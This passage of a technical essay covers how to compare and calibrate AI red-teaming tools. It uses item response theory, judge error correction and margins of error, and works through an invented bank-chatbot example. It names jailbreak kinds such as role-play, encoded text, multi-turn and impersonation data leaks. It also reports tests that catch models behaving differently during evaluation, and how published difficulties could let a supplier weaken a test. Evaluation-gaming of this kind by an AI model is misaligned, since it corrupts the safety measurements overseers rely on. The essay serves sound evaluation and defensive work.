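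Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. To fix the scale, they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because that was too little information to place them relative to the rest of the network.

Since the method needs only average scores, a team could use it on published pass rates from red-teaming tools. It predicted scores fairly well on capability benchmarks, where the fitted values explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But a single capability number can't represent a model that is strong in one area and weak in another, so the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several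 Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images.

The 2024 jailbreak results from Brokman and colleagues have the same problem. With one resistance per model and one difficulty per tool, an ordinary least-squares fit to the log-odds of the 16 pass rates gives these predictions for the two models that changed places:

| Model and tool | Predicted pass rate | Observed pass rate |
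|---|---|---|
| Command R, PyRIT | 82% | 92% |
| Mistral Small, PyRIT | 85% | 70% |
| Command R, Giskard | 72% | 43% |
| Mistral Small, Giskard | 76% | 82% |

The fit puts Mistral Small slightly ahead on both tools, so it misses the reversal. Giving each tool its own slope wouldn't help, because a single resistance value per model still ranks the models in the same order on both tools. Either the judges' errors were much larger than the researchers estimated, or the two tools test different kinds of resistance.

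Published scores also have a selection problem. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) argues that simple averages give misleading rankings when systems are tested on different items of widely varying difficulty. IRT can correct for this if the missing results don't bias its estimates. But a supplier that runs three tools and publishes only the best result creates gaps in the data that depend on the results themselves. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab advises analysts to account for why results are missing before they fill in or ignore the gaps.

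### How many kinds of resistance are there?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran what they believe is the largest analysis of this kind on safety benchmarks. They sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to up to 192 language models and collected one reply per prompt at temperature 0. They scored the replies with each benchmark's own judge, then removed prompts that nobody could score or that every model handled the same way, which left 5,067. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

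They first fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave each language model eight resistance estimates. Then they used factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete scores to look for underlying traits, or factors, that make several of these estimates rise and fall together.

One factor explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The three are:

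| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

Unlike on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a model scores well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering the prompts, which only look harmful. Resistance on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlates at 0.89, but both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. A red-teaming scan that sends only attacks would miss the refusals of harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect pass rate.

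Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Contextual harm is closer, at 0.65.

The third factor is the least certain. In a second analysis, which fitted all the prompts at once, two factors scored better on one common criterion, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The factors may also reflect how responses were judged, because the three groups of benchmarks exactly match the types of judge in the table. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark, the only other one scored by text matching. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would show how much of the "contextual harm" factor comes from the judge.

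The opposition between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is harder to explain away, since language models judged both and the trade-off makes sense.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI developer Ai2, found a different pair of traits, which match safety and general reasoning. It analyzed the results of 100 open-weight models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them safety benchmarks. It used multidimensional IRT, in which a model has several abilities and each question can depend on more than one. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure.

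Some safety benchmarks mostly measure reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in which not knowing the answer counts as safe, correlate at −0.89 with reasoning, so weaker models tend to look safer.

The jailbreak results are more encouraging for linking tools. Scores on five sets of harmful or jailbreak prompts, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, all correlate strongly with the safety dimension, with absolute values between 0.84 and 0.91. Resistance to fixed jailbreaks may therefore be close to a single trait, at least among open-weight models released by March 2025, the date of the newest model Ai2 used.

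A single resistance score probably doesn't cover every attack. In Cisco's data, GPT-5.4 resisted single-turn prompts far better than Nova 2 Lite but resisted multi-turn attacks far worse. If each model had a single level of resistance, their order would not reverse. The number of factors also depends on which tests a study includes. Ai2 included reasoning tests and found a reasoning dimension, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests. Neither study included attacks that adapt to the target.

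### Linking tools factor by factor

With two or more factors, a single safety number is an average whose weights someone has to choose. Suppose model X has a resistance of 2 to role-plays and 0 to encoded text, and model Y has the opposite. On probes with a difficulty of 0, the pass rates are:

| | Only role-plays | Only encoded text | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | 69% |
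| Model Y | 50% | 88% | 69% |

An average resistance of 1 would rate both models equally safe and predict a 73% pass rate for each on every tool. That prediction would be off by 15 to 23 points on the first two tools. No conversion between those two tools could work for both models, however many probes the team ran.

The team can still link the parts of the tools that measure the same thing. It would group the probes by factor, estimate a separate resistance for each group, and compare, for example, one tool's role-play results with the other's. If only one tool contained multi-turn attacks, the team could report the multi-turn results but couldn't link them to the other tool.

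Probes have to be grouped individually because a tool's own categories can mix different kinds of probes. Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than the rest of that benchmark. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts were harmless, and these were more closely related to reasoning.

Factors can also compensate for each other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the picture is too noisy. In red teaming, a target can withstand an encoded request either because it recognises the harm or because it can't decode the text. ChatGLM3 probably had a high pass rate on Zulu requests because it couldn't decode them. An analysis that includes reasoning as a separate factor could distinguish the two causes. The difference matters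 to a buyer because resistance that comes from incompetence may disappear in the next version.

### Shorter tests

Knowing the difficulty of each probe also lets a team run fewer of them. In the two-parameter model, the information that a probe gives about a target is:

Information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A probe that the target withstands half the time gives about 13 times as much information about the target's resistance as one it withstands 98% of the time, if both probes are equally good at separating stronger targets from weaker ones. An adaptive test therefore estimates the target's resistance after every reply and picks the most informative remaining probe.

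Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten adaptively chosen prompts to recover models' rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also built three fixed tests of 25 prompts, one per factor. For models not used to choose the prompts, the rank correlations with the full results were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size gave 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so selecting the prompts made much difference only for truthfulness.

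*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found both large savings from adaptive selection and strong random baselines. It studied six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models each. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 prompts, the two methods were almost level. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection from the start. On SafetyBench, random selection was clearly better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method had not reached 0.90 with 3,000.

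A rank correlation above 0.9 also leaves room for many small ranking errors. Spagliardi and colleagues tested their methods on ten models at a time. If the first and second of ten models swapped places, as did the third and fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. A short test can separate strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing between two similar models needs the long test.

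IRT also appears to help when pass rates are near 100%. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95%, yet their estimated resistance ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The scale spreads out models whose pass rates are close together. Some of these differences are large even without the scale, since a model at 95.7% failed 43 times and one at 99.9% failed once. But the scale also magnifies differences due to chance. A second failure would double the failure rate of the model at 99.9% and lower its estimated resistance by about 0.7 units on the one-parameter scale.

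The pattern of passes and failures can also show that something is wrong with a run, such as when a target withstands hard probes but fails easy ones, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check for such patterns on models instructed to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation, either on every prompt or only on certain ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 80% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones. Comparing the target's resistance with its own earlier result caught 84% of the uniform cases. These models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

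Ai2 points out that someone could use published difficulties to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass. A supplier who can choose which of a tool's probes to run could do the same.

### Too few models, and too many relatives

Estimating a probe's difficulty reliably requires testing many models. Even if a team knew each model's resistance exactly, one reply from each of ten models would leave a 95% margin of at least ±1.2 units on the probe's difficulty. One unit separates a pass rate of 50%, where the curve is steepest, from one of 73%. With 100 models, the margin would be at least ±0.4 units.

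Repeating the probe on the same ten models helps less than it seems to, because repetition reduces the noise in each model's result but doesn't add independent models (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*).

Many of the models are not independent. Of the 192 in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from the same family share training data and weaknesses, so they tend to fail the same probes. By the usual formula for correlated samples, ten models whose results correlate at 0.5 give about as much information as two independent ones. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that most methods for shortening test suites either ignore relationships between models or need access to the models' internals.

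In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested methods for fitting item response models under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Some classical methods couldn't handle the number of questions. Faster methods could, but their estimates of question difficulty and model rankings were unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one because models cluster by family and generation.

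Estimates from real data are similarly unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half, and checked them in the other. The prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, or 68% when the researchers added a statistical penalty against extreme values. A team with ten reference models should expect worse. It would do better to estimate one difficulty per tool or per group of probes, because errors on individual probes partly cancel out in an average.

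### Does a probe have one difficulty?

Putting all tools on one scale assumes that a probe is equally hard for two targets with the same resistance. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) offers some support for this. It ranked harmful requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for pairs that included a model with a different type of defence. A filter in front of a commercial chatbot could likewise change the difficulty of some probes and leave others unchanged.

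A model's training also affects how difficult a probe is for it. The AIM role-play prompt was much easier for Llama 3 to resist than for GPT-3.5, probably because Llama 3 recognised it. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore treat difficulties as specific to the models in the study rather than as fixed properties of the prompts.

How a tool runs a probe can matter as much as the probe's text. Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards that ran the same knowledge test, MMLU, with different procedures, and the models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. If two tools send an identical probe with different system prompts or reply limits, its difficulty may also change, and linking the tools through that probe would make the change look like a difference between the targets.

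### Probes that exist only once

The three safety studies used fixed prompts, but PyRIT, promptfoo and Giskard can generate probes during the run. If a probe is run against only one target and that target fails, nobody can tell whether the probe was hard or the target was weak.

Saving the generated probes and sending them to the reference models would give misleading difficulty estimates, because an attacking model that adapts to its target writes messages that exploit that target's replies. Those messages would probably work less well on other models, so the probes would look easy to pass and the target would look weak for failing them.

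Another option is to predict a probe's difficulty from its text. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) attempts this for tasks given to AI agents, but a gap in accuracy remains on benchmarks the predictor has never seen. The predictor would not have seen a new tool's probes either.

Assigning a difficulty to the whole attack procedure seems more promising. Each "item" would combine a goal with a specific attacking model, its instructions and its turn limit, and the outcome would be whether the attacker reached the goal. Targets would receive different messages but face the same item. The team could run each item several times per target and fit the difficulty model to the number of successes, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does for repeated attempts at ordinary questions. Changing the attacking model would create a new set of items, so the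 team would have to estimate all the difficulties again. The method would also leave out application-specific goals, which can't be the same for every target.

No published study appears to have applied IRT to several red-teaming tools together, with fixed or generated probes.

### Judge errors in the difficulty estimates

A judge that misses successful attacks makes a probe look easier to pass than it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes judges that disagree about the same replies, and such judges would also produce different difficulties for the same probe. With the TPR of 0.76 and FPR of 0.16 from the earlier examples, reported pass rates can only fall between 24% and 84%. If one target is three units above a probe's difficulty and another is one unit below it, their true pass rates are 95% and 27%, but their reported rates are 81% and 40%. The one-parameter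 formula would then place them 1.5 units above and 0.4 below, so a gap of four units shrinks to less than two.

If errors like these were the same for every model, a z-score would cancel them but IRT would not, because its curve assumes that pass rates can approach 0% and 100%.

More complex versions of IRT add a floor and a ceiling to the curve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both. By one of their two criteria, the floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, and they suspect a lenient judge was the reason. The ceiling never helped, and with only about 170 models the fitting often failed. It would be safer to set the floor and ceiling from the judge's measured error rates than to estimate them while fitting the curve.

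If the judge is worse on one kind of attack, its errors can also look like a separate factor. garak's malware judge agreed with the reference judge on only 21% of replies, so an analysis of those verdicts might find a "malware" factor that mostly reflects the judge's errors. Scoring all the replies with one well-tested judge before fitting the model would reduce this risk.

That requires the individual replies, or at least a verdict for every probe and target. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records routinely. A supplier's report with only a pass rate is enough for the cruder method of Ho and colleagues, but not for separating the factors or checking the judge.

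## How would a team calibrate two tools in practice?

In this invented example, a company has scanned its customer-service chatbot with tool A for a year and wants to switch to tool B. When it runs both on the same chatbot, tool A reports a pass rate of 92% and tool B reports 71%. The team wants to know what causes the 21-point gap and whether it can compare next year's scores with last year's.

No standard procedure for this seems to exist, but a team could combine the methods from the previous sections in eight steps:

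| Step | Cause of disagreement it removes | Main cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the threat model | Different goals and definitions of success | A few days of discussion |
| 2. Match the categories | Different mixes of probes | 600 of tool A's probes drop out |
| 3. Fix the target's settings and the number of attempts | Different configurations and counting rules | A new scan with each tool |
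| 4. Run both tools on reference models as well | Different average difficulty | 28,000 more replies |
| 5. Keep every transcript | None, but step 6 depends on it | Secure storage |
| 6. Rescore with one judge and check it by hand | Different judges | 3,600 hand labels |
| 7. Report each category with an interval | None, but it shows which gaps could be chance | Very little |
| 8. Test the link on models left out of it | None, but it shows how wrong a converted score can be | Very little |

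### Making the two scans comparable

The team starts with the threat model because, according to CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design*, a poor match between a red team's tools and the organisation's priorities can create a false sense of security. Here the attacker is an anonymous member of the public who types English messages into the chat page, sends one message per conversation and tries each attack up to five times. The attacker wants either another customer's personal data or help with fraud. An attack succeeds if the reply contains a customer's data or instructions for fraud that someone could follow. The team puts invented customer records into a test copy of the chatbot so that it can test for leaks without putting real customers at risk.

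Tool A has 1,000 probes, but 600 of them try to provoke offensive text, which is outside this threat model. The chatbot withstands 97% of the offensive-text probes, 88% of the 200 fraud probes and 81% of the 200 data-leak probes. Tool B has 150 fraud probes and 150 data-leak probes, with pass rates of 74% and 68%. If the team excludes the offensive-text probes and weights fraud and data leaks equally, tool A's pass rate falls from 92% to 84.5%. Tool B's stays at 71%, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 13.5.

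Someone also has to read the probes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend choosing only prompts for which a compliant reply would meet the success criteria. As a quick check, Promptfoo suggests sending the harmful requests without any attack technique. If many of them succeed, the team should look for harmless requests or a faulty judge before it attributes the result to the chatbot.

Both tools must then reach the chatbot in the same way, with the system prompt, filters and temperature that customers will get. Small technical choices can also change the results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose, varying the chat template (the formatting that marks who is speaking), the model's numerical precision and the filter on the attack's characters. The attack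 success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message.

The tools in the example also count failures differently. Tool A makes one attempt per probe, while tool B makes five and records a failure if any of them gets through. The team sets both to five attempts, turns off early stopping and scores every reply separately. To decide whether to launch, it can still calculate a best-of-five rate from the same records, since that matches the attacker in its threat model.

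The chatbot's pass rates change as follows:

| | Fraud, tool A | Fraud, tool B | Data leaks, tool A | Data leaks, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool's default settings | 88% | 74% | 81% | 68% |
| Same settings and attempts | 88% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| One judge, corrected by hand | 82% | 73% | 79% | 62% |

In the second row, the tools nearly agree because tool B's judge missed many successful attacks, which made its harder probes look about as easy as tool A's. When a common judge scores both tools' replies, the gap grows to nine points for fraud and 17 for data leaks. Two uncorrected rates can match by coincidence, so a team needs to check the rates even when the tools agree.

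### Rescoring the replies

To rescore replies, the team must have kept them along with the exact text that produced them. In *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for jailbreak research, Beyer and others point out that some chat templates insert the current date automatically. An identical scan next month would therefore send slightly different text. Their software stores the full sequence the model received at every step, including the system message. With a commercial chatbot, the team may see only its own part of the input, so it should at least record the version, the date and every setting it controls.

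The team gives the common judge the threat model's definition of success. People then label 100 randomly chosen replies for each combination of system, tool and category, without knowing which tool or model produced them. The judge flags 35% of all the chatbot's replies to tool B's data-leak probes. In the sample, the judge flags 34 replies and people flag 37, so the team applies the prediction-powered correction from the section on judges, adding three points to get an attack success rate of 38%.

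Labelling replies from only one model would take less work but is risky, because the gap between two judges can differ across models. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on more than five million replies. The gap between the two judges' success rates varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. One comparison showed clear differences between four models all derived from Mistral 7B. They recommend that anyone who introduces a new attack or defence check about 100 replies by hand.

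One hundred labels for each combination of system, tool and category are enough to expose a judge that fails badly on one system, but they leave some uncertainty in the correction. If people and the judge disagree on five of the 100 replies, the margin of error is about ±4 points. For the chatbot and eight reference models, with two tools and two categories, the total is 3,600 labels, or 60 hours of work at a minute each. The replies are cheap by comparison, because 31,500 of them would cost $315 at one cent each.

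A team that doesn't have 60 hours for labelling could label only the responses from the chatbot and two or three dissimilar reference models. It would then have to assume that the judge makes similar errors on the remaining models. If the judge's error rates differ widely among the labelled models, that assumption is wrong and the team needs to label the others too.

### Linking the tools and testing the link

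The reference models need the chatbot's system prompt, filters and invented customer records, because a bare model has no customer data to leak. These are the corrected pass rates for fraud:

| Reference model | Tool A | Tool B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 48% | −14 |
| 2 | 70% | 67% | −3 |
| 3 | 74% | 63% | −11 |
| 4 | 77% | 73% | −4 |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 6 | 84% | 72% | −12 |
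| 7 | 87% | 84% | −3 |
| 8 | 90% | 83% | −7 |
| Mean | 78% | 70% | −8 |

Tool B's fraud probes are harder and lower pass rates by eight points on average, so the simplest link subtracts eight points from a tool A score. With only eight models, this is safer than the linear link described earlier, which also has to estimate a slope. The chatbot's 82% on tool A converts to 74% on tool B, where its observed pass rate is 73%. The nine-point gap for fraud therefore comes almost entirely from the difficulty of the probes.

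To test the link, the team leaves out one model at a time and predicts its tool B score from its tool A score and the average difference between the tools on the other seven models. Without model 1, the average difference is about seven points, so the team predicts that model 1 will score 55% on tool B. That prediction is off by seven points. Across all eight models, the average error is 4.3 points. The average error is 9.1 points if the team ignores tool A and predicts each model's tool B score from the other models' average on tool B. The link is useful because it roughly halves the error. If several models come from one family, the team should leave out the whole family at once, because including similar models makes the test too easy.

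For a new system, the 95% prediction interval is about ±11 points, so the chatbot's converted fraud score of 74% could correspond to a tool B score anywhere from 63% to 85%. The company can use last year's scores to see whether the chatbot was very weak or very strong by tool B's standard, but it can't use them to show an improvement of five points. To show that, it should rerun last year's version with tool B.

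### What to do if the tools still disagree

For data leaks, the reference models average 74% on tool A and 73% on tool B, and the prediction interval is about ±13 points. The chatbot's 79% on tool A converts to 78% on tool B, with a range of 65% to 91%. Its observed rate on tool B is 62%, which is below that range.

The team should first rule out simple explanations for the difference in pass rates. It can repeat a few dozen probes with each tool in case the provider changed the model between scans, and ask a second person to label the same sample of replies. It can also send some of tool B's probes through tool A. If the same text gets different results, the difference comes from how the tools send it, perhaps because one of them adds its own system message.

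If none of this explains the gap, the team reads the successful attacks. Suppose that in 60 of tool B's 150 data-leak probes the user pretends to be a bank employee, and tool A has no probes of this kind. The chatbot withstands 30% of the attempts with these probes and 83% with the other 90. The tools then disagree because the chatbot has a weakness that tool A couldn't find. The team should fix the weakness and report impersonation as a separate category.

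Splitting a category after seeing the results is risky because a team that tries enough splits will eventually find one that makes the tools agree. Before claiming that the remaining data-leak probes match, the team should recalculate the reference models' rates on the same 90 probes and, ideally, test the new split with new probes.

If the team can't explain the difference between the two rates from the transcripts, it should publish both with a description of each tool's probes and leave the two scales unlinked for that category. For a launch decision, using the lower pass rate would be prudent.

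### How much of a difference could be chance?

For a pass rate p on n independent probes, the usual 95% margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a pass rate of 90% and 100 probes, the margin of error is about ±6 points, or 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many probes. If two tools each use 100 different probes and both pass rates are near 90%, the margin on the difference between the rates is about ±8 points.

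The margin of error is widest when the measured rate is near 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. Commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often test a subset of 40 or 50 without explaining how they chose it. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, however, that 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate a very large effect.

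Repeated attempts on one probe are not new probes. If a chatbot always falls for a certain prompt, the tenth reply to it adds nothing to the first. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same probe. For m probes with K attempts each, the margin for probes of this kind is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ (m × K))

Here are the margins for 100 probes with ten attempts each and a pass rate of 90%:

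| Correlation between attempts (ρ) | Treating all 1,000 replies as separate probes | For these 100 probes only | For similar probes in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| 0.5 | ±1.9 points | ±1.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1 | ±1.9 points | 0 | ±5.9 points |

The first method gives the wrong margin whenever attempts are correlated, and whether that margin is too narrow or too wide depends on whether the team is asking about these 100 probes or about others. In the last row, each probe either always works or never does, so the team knows exactly how the chatbot handles these probes but knows no more about other probes than if it had sent each one once. A team that can collect only 1,000 replies would learn more by sending 500 probes twice each, which would reduce the margin in the middle row from ±4.4 points to ±2.3.

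Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all the questions that might have been in the set. They tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website, points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

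Analysts commonly average the question scores and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide. Keller and colleagues got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which is closely related to item response theory. The model requires more assumptions than a simple average, but an analyst can check some of them.

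A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied more between questions but were more consistent when the same question was repeated. If two categories of probes differed in this way, a red team would gain more from adding new probes to the category that resembled the table task and from repeating existing probes in the other. In another benchmark, human difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so a tool's own "easy" and "hard" labels may be unreliable too.

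These results concern capability tests. Generalized accuracy refers only to questions similar to those in the benchmark, and this limit matters more in red teaming. Tool A's data-leak probes could give a very precise estimate for similar probes, but the company would still know nothing about impersonation.

The first kind of interval is enough to compare two versions of the chatbot on identical probes. The company needs the second, wider kind for any claim about how the chatbot would handle other attacks in the same category.

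### What shared software can fix

Teams could remove some causes of disagreement by all running their attacks with the same well-tested code. *AdversariaLLM* contains 12 attack methods and corrected chat templates for the models it supports, and it requires users to specify the numerical precision. A companion package, JudgeZoo, includes 13 judges from earlier research and warns users when their settings differ from the original ones.

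Fixing errors in how earlier tools handled tokens, the text fragments that a model reads, raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The model, prompts and attack method stayed the same. Some earlier tools also reported attacks that nobody could carry out by typing, because no ordinary text produces the required token sequence. In some runs, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks could not be typed.

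Processing several prompts at once can also change the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software gave the same reply to a prompt in a batch as to that prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the toolbox. Different hardware can still produce slightly different results.

The toolbox records the number of queries, the time and the computation used, and it separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it. That would help with step 3, since Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. According to the comparison in *AdversariaLLM*, garak tracks only the total running time of a scan.

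The company in the example couldn't use the toolbox for its scans, because the toolbox focuses on open-weight models and doesn't yet directly support separate defences such as filters. It could use JudgeZoo, which works on its own, to rescore the replies. The team would still have to decide which goals matter to a bank, write its own definition of success, and label replies by hand to check whether the general-purpose judges recognise a leaked customer record.

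### What a report should include

Most suppliers' customers will never run this procedure themselves, so they depend on what the supplier's report discloses. Chouldechova and colleagues end their paper with four recommendations, and Promptfoo lists nine questions to ask about any published attack success rate. Combined with the advice from Beyer and colleagues on settings, margins and harmless requests, they come down to these:

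- Who is the attacker, what counts as success, and which version of which policy defines the harm?
- Which probes did the team run, and did anyone check that complying with them would be harmful?
- What is the success rate of the same requests without any attack technique?
- Does the rate count attempts, prompts or goals, how many attempts did each get, and did the tool stop at the first success?
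- Which version of the target did the team test, with which system prompt, filters and sampling settings?
- Which judge scored the replies, and what are its true and false positive rates for each target and attack method?
- How did the team weight the categories, and what is the margin of error for each one?
- How many harmless requests did the target refuse?

Promptfoo has a commercial interest in this subject, and its post with the nine questions also promotes its own judges and attack strategies. The company says its judges are tuned on millions of replies but doesn't give their error rates, though it tells readers to ask for them. The questions are still good, and most of them follow from the work of Chouldechova and colleagues. Promptfoo advises treating a rate as a rough indication if the publication doesn't answer these questions.

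### What standards and official guidance require

No current standard or official guidance from NIST, ISO, MLCommons or OWASP appears to require all of this information or to set a minimum accuracy for red-teaming tools.

The closest official documents cover ordinary benchmarks. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices that includes a section on analysing and reporting results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). This guidance calls for using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and for checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Both points match step 6, but the document explicitly excludes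 red teaming and the interpretation of results.

The same document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer would have trouble meeting these requirements with a pass rate from an undisclosed probe library and an untested judge. However, the requirements cover how developers evaluate their models and don't set an accuracy threshold for a tool.

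ISO published a general overview of AI testing in November 2025, and two more specific documents are in development. ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 will give guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming, according to the scope published by Serbia's standards body (ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Part 8 of the same series covers the quality of generative AI systems that take and produce text. ISO says it will contain requirements and guidance, including methods for interpreting results and best practices for documentation. Singapore proposed Part 8 to standardise benchmarking and red teaming (SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*), so it seems more likely than Part 7 to contain future reporting rules.

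OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide for buyers of testing services and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide tells buyers to demand transparent metrics, reproducible results and human verification of severe findings. It also warns against scores whose calculation the vendor doesn't explain. The article mentions no numerical threshold, and nothing obliges vendors to comply. MLCommons' rules for quoting a grade apply only to its own benchmark.

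NIST has a newer programme, AITE, that tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics and scoring (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). It doesn't evaluate red-teaming tools, but a similar scheme for them could supply private anchor probes and a common judge. Until such a scheme exists, a buyer can write the questions above into a contract and ask for the transcripts as well as the pass rate.
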